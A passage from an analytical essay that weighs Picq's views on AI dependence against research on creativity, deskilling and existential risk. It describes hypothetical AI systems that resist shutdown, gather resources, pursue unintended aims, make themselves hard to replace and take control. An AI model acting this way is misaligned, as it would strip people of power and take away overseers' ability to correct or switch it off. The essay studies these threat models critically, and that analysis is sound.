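Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked people to write short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. Across the final 293 stories, 600 evaluators found those with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But the stories with AI ideas also resembled each other more than the stories written without them.

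Later work supports both findings. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found that people working with AI scored slightly higher on creativity than people working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their ideas were also much less diverse, by 0.86 of a standard deviation.

AI's effect on variety depends on the stage at which writers use it. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors without AI, with ideas from AI, or with AI polishing their own ideas. Without AI, the non-native speakers contributed more variety. AI-supplied ideas reduced variety in both groups and left no detectable difference between them, while AI polishing preserved both the variety and the difference. Writers generally received better ratings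 when they used AI-supplied ideas, so each had a good reason to accept them even though the group's variety fell. This can happen without anyone being lazy, so it is a different problem from the one Picq describes.

All of this concerns what people write rather than how they think. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, warn that widespread use of the same models could standardize the varied language, perspectives and reasoning in which they see cognitive diversity. But similar stories don't necessarily reflect similar thinking. Two writers who accept the same suggested plot will write similar stories even if each had a different plot in mind, and each may return to their own next time. The metaphor experiment fits this reading, since the writing stayed varied when the AI worked on the writers' own ideas.

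To show a loss of cognitive diversity, researchers would have to let people use AI for a while, take it away, and check whether their unaided ideas had become more alike than those of people who had never used it. Doshi and Hauser's comparison of stories written with and without AI ideas cannot show this. Studies of what models write on their own are even less relevant, because they don't test how using AI affects people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), for example, reports that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less varied than people's ideas in all five datasets examined.

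Uniform writing could still eventually narrow people's thinking, because people learn from what they read. If schoolbooks, news and novels all drew on a few AI models, children would grow up exposed to fewer ways of thinking. A short writing experiment could not detect such a slow change.

### From an afternoon to a civilization

Liu's participants used AI for about 15 minutes and the Turkish students for four lessons, while Picq is talking about the fate of the human species. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why evidence on a larger scale is hard to get. Controlled experiments can measure whether people are acquiring skills, but only in small groups. Usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they could do without AI. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

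*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Most users who showed stronger signs of replacing practice with AI tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users on the rosters of two major contests that prohibit AI. This is probably a selection effect, since programmers who let AI replace their practice would have trouble qualifying. Societies have many similar checks, including exams and professional licenses, and a general decline in skill would have to occur despite them.

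Even a general decline in skill would not be enough to prove Picq's argument, which also requires that dependence give machines power over people. None of these experiments tests that. A student who cannot add fractions without a chatbot is worse at mathematics, but that does not show that the chatbot has power over the student.

The evidence does not refute Picq either, because a slow decline could begin with small, uneven losses like these. The tools have also changed since most of these experiments. Shen and Tamkin's participants had to type questions into a chat window, which made them think about the task. The two researchers expect a greater loss from agents that do the work with less prompting.

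Picq's advice to stay active fits the findings on hints and explanations, but people may find it hard to follow. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Even after the researchers made the ban more explicit for the next pilot, about a quarter still did.

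## Which existential-risk arguments does Picq answer, and which does he leave open?

Machines could in principle seize power even from people who had kept all their skills. Picq denies that this will happen, but his denial concerns robots that turn on their makers, and the main arguments for existential risk do not depend on such robots. Many AI researchers take those arguments seriously. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) cites a survey of 2,778 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing something as bad as human extinction.

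### Danger without hostility

The oldest argument concerns speed. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, like many others who retell the argument, leave out this condition, although the risk is that the machine won't meet it.

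The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the loop into a simple equation in *Superintelligence* (2014):

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is the difficulty of improving it further. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, O grows along with I. If R stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If R rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows at a steady rate, and if R rises faster than I, progress slows down. So Good's intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder, which nobody can work out by reasoning alone.

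Bostrom's other two claims are about goals. He argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine kind. He also argues that most goals give a machine the same intermediate aims. Whether its goal is to cure a disease or win at chess, it will do better with more computers, energy and money, and it will fail if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if it has no fear of death or love of power.

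These claims show that a dangerous machine is possible, but not that anyone will build one. A system that finishes a task and stops has little reason to resist shutdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to close this gap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers do not write a modern AI's aims line by line but grow the system through training, so it may end up pursuing something that only overlaps with what they rewarded. One of their comparisons comes from human evolution, Picq's own field. Natural selection favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners that contain almost no energy. They conclude that a superhuman AI with such accidental aims would put the planet's matter and energy to its own uses, and people would die as a side effect.

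El Louadi and Ben Romdhane object that an AI's opacity does not prove that it has a strategy. That is fair, and Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain than their analogy justifies. But the argument Yudkowsky and Soares make does not require the machine to be malicious, so Picq cannot answer it by dismissing Terminator scenarios.

Picq's French critics Pièces et main d'œuvre made a rough version of this argument in 2017. The collective could not see why machines with so much intelligence, autonomy and power would care about preserving the human species, unless they were extraordinarily benevolent or indifferent, which it thought absurd. But if Bostrom is right, indifference would not protect us, because an indifferent machine is dangerous as soon as it has a use for the land and energy that people depend on. The collective came closer to this point a few lines later, when it wrote that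 replacing human surroundings with a "technotope", an environment made for technology, would cause the resident species to die out, as happens when towns and plantations replace tropical forests.

To answer the objection, Picq would have to explain either why capable machines would keep us around or why they would never be able to choose. He does neither in the passages the collective quotes or in his Dassault Systèmes interview.

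He may think the question remote because he equates strong AI with sentient machines. In *IA, quo vadis ?*, Andler and Khamassi (2025) distinguish between people who want AI to be a synthetic version of human intelligence, identical to the original and therefore with an inner life, and those who want only a substitute that solves problems by whatever means work. Bostrom's argument applies just as well to the substitute. Andler and Khamassi doubt that general AI is certain to arrive, but they hold that it would require some autonomy, meaning the ability to set its own goals and order its actions to reach them. If they are right, anyone who expects very capable general machines should also expect them to have goals.

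Picq names none of these risk theorists in the interview. The collective lists the authors he cites in the robot section of his 2017 book. The list includes Karel Čapek, whose 1920 play introduced the word "robot" and depicted a robot uprising, and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. It does not include Good or Bostrom, but it may be incomplete. Most of the other works discussed here came out after Picq's main books on AI. His 2019 book and his Nantes lecture are about AI throughout, so he may well discuss Bostrom there.

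### How near is the loop?

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane also objected in 2025 that nobody had observed an AI improving itself on its own, and that Good's intelligence explosion remained theoretical. The explosion is still theoretical, but the evidence has changed a lot since then.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled about every four months. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports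 that some abilities are still improving exponentially. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

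The models are weaker at judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters for Good's loop because choosing what to research requires judgment.

The most direct evidence on the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic opened its internal data. According to a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further. In Bostrom's terms,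 O is rising because of AI. The evidence about R is harder to judge from outside because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A doubling of speed does not show that the acceleration will compound. The writer Ramez Naam thinks such extrapolations badly overstate what AI does at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares them with the companies' own records of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

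Picq's position has a problem however that dispute is settled. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their makers did not intend. Their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic said. The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but removed nothing. A later review with much more access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

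Even if the models of July 2026 pose little risk, stronger ones could be dangerous, because any safety that comes from weakness lasts only as long as the weakness does. Picq has never relied on machines staying weak, and in 2017 he was already telling readers to prepare for their growing autonomy. He therefore needs another reason to think that capable machines will not change who holds power.

### The gorilla problem

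In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell bases a warning about AI on apes, which Picq has spent his life studying. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line too. Humans became more intelligent, and gorillas' survival now depends on what humans decide. Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether people could keep their power and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines.

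Picq himself supplies evidence for existential risk when he predicts the end of wild apes by 2050. He expects the last survivors to live in whatever forests humans have not destroyed or, more probably, in zoos. A few lines later he asks how we will evolve with robots and AI. The apes' fate is one possible answer, but he draws a different lesson from it, that we should learn to understand other intelligences. Yet even a perfect understanding of human psychology would not have saved the gorillas' forest from people who wanted farmland.

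Russell's argument does not depend on Picq's date. Mountain gorillas have recovered to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect them. This supports Russell's point, since human decisions drove both their decline and their recovery.

The analogy has weak spots. Picq, who emphasizes the social brain, would be quick to say that humans took over the planet by cooperating in huge numbers and passing on what they learned, as well as through individual cleverness. But AI systems can also work in large groups, and they can copy what they have learned exactly. A better reply is that people design AI, whereas gorillas did not design us. Russell bases his own remedy on this difference. He wants machines to remain uncertain about what people want, and therefore to let people correct them or switch them off. Picq advises people to stay active but offers no comparable engineering proposal.

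### Selection without a breeder

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, starts from the same premise as Picq's "Darwinian digital space" but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion.

Natural selection can work without genes, as long as there is variation, a way for traits to pass from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI meets these conditions because companies build many models, derive new ones from old ones, and drop those that customers reject or rivals outdo. Hendrycks argues that autonomy will be one of the traits that spread, because a company that lets its AI act without waiting for human approval will often beat a more careful competitor. An AI that appears helpful, or makes itself hard to replace, will also be copied more than one that is easy to retire. Hendrycks calls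 such systems selfish in the biologist's sense, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they feel anything.

Picq could point to many cases of animals cooperating, but Hendrycks argues that the usual causes of cooperation would not reliably protect people from AIs. Animals help their relatives, and an AI's nearest relatives are other AIs. Animals also return favors, but this would give an AI a reason to help us only while we had something to offer.

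A good objection is that, so far, people decide which models to train and sell, so the process looks more like breeding than natural selection, and breeders turned wolves into dogs. But dog breeders could reject a vicious animal and stay in business. A company that would go out of business by choosing a safer model is not really free to choose it. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes AI companies as all underinvesting in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". Benton was an insider with a case to make, but the account fits what Hendrycks predicted.

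These pressures could undermine the co-evolution Picq hopes for. His reassuring example, the mutual dependence of the orchid and the butterfly, illustrates co-adaptation, which he distinguishes from co-evolution. Predators and prey also co-evolve, as do parasites and hosts, so two parties can shape each other without both doing well. For humans and machines to resemble the orchid and the butterfly, the machines would have to keep depending on us. They do at present, because people make the chips and run the power stations, but companies have a strong incentive to automate that work too. If that dependence ended, people would have to control what selection rewards, through rules that stop developers from profiting by recklessness. Hendrycks recommends similar measures, along with research on how to give AIs better aims.

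People would also have to keep up with AI. Picq told Dassault Systèmes that we are "a very malleable species" and can change very rapidly. That is true by the standards of paleontology, but AI may change much faster. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, which it may not, it will double 36 times in the 12 years a child spends in school from age six to eighteen.

### Gradual disempowerment

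*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, comes closest to Picq's own fear. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if there is no coup and no AI suddenly becomes much more capable than the rest.

The argument starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Stories and customs spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests, even if every law and election stays in place. States funded by oil already tend to be less responsive to their citizens than states funded by taxes. Losses of human influence in different areas also reinforce each other, because whoever gains from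 an automated economy can pay for political influence and for media that make the arrangement seem normal.

Kulveit and Picq agree that nobody has to attack us and that each handover can look sensible when it happens. They disagree about why people go along with it. Picq argues that comfort makes people passive and their abilities decay, while in Kulveit's account people can be as energetic and skilled as ever. An accountant might work hard, study in the evenings and never let a chatbot do her thinking. If software does her job for a hundredth of her salary, her employer will still replace her, and an employer who keeps her on out of loyalty may lose the firm. This can happen without deskilling, whatever the experiments on deskilling eventually show.

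For the same reason, Picq's advice protects people only temporarily. An accountant who uses AI to extend her own abilities keeps her job only as long as she and the AI together do better than the AI alone. Picq has described this competitive pressure himself but doesn't draw that conclusion. When he defends robots in French factories because the alternative is moving production abroad, he is saying that competition leaves the manufacturer little choice.

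This also changes the argument about voluntary servitude. La Boétie could tell subjects to stop serving because the tyrant depended on their service. If machines did the tyrant's work, a general strike would not trouble him. Pièces et main d'œuvre anticipated this in 2017, describing a future population that was superfluous as labor and too poor to matter as a market. The collective blamed the human owners of the machines, whereas Kulveit's group thinks that even the owners could eventually lose control, because competition constrains them too.

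The law protects the votes and property of pensioners and shareholders even though they do no work, so an obvious objection to Kulveit is that people can keep power without being useful. That protection might continue, perhaps for a long time if AI systems faithfully served the people they represented. But pensioners depend on a state that still needs their children to work and pay taxes, so they are a poor guide to a society in which hardly anyone is needed. Kulveit and colleagues therefore look for collective remedies, such as measuring how much influence people retain and limiting how much AIs acquire. Picq's individuals could not do this by acting separately, however alert they were.

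### The case for watching people

Picq's emphasis on human behavior can still be defended. Its best-known support is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform societies. They argue that how fast AI affects society will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capabilities, and they are skeptical of a superintelligence that nobody can control. They wrote before METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, but faster research does not by itself make hospitals or courts adopt AI faster.

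If they are right, power will pass to machines mostly through people's decisions, such as a hospital's decision to stop having doctors check the AI's readings. Someone with authority approves each decision and could refuse or attach conditions. In that case, Picq is right to focus on the people who hand over the work.

Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised that the models in METR's November tests fell short on open-ended tasks. The models do worse on those tasks than on work that a computer can check, which strengthens Picq's case against passivity, because people who trust AI equally with both will hand it the judgments it makes worst. METR's staff rejected every evaluation that the models designed, but they could do so only because they knew how to design one themselves. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, those with an AI assistant trailed the others most at finding errors,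 and a society that had lost that skill would accept much of the work that METR's staff rejected.

Human alertness would be useful even if Yudkowsky and Soares were right about the aims machines might have. An AI with bad aims could do more harm if people had already given it control of banks, laboratories and power grids and forgotten how to run them by hand. The habits Picq warns against would therefore make a machine takeover easier, although he presents the danger they pose as an alternative to one.

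Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice, however, centers on a society's resilience, its ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, rather than on individual effort. A hospital could apply Picq's advice by requiring its doctors to do some of their readings without AI, so that they would not have to rely on their own willpower.
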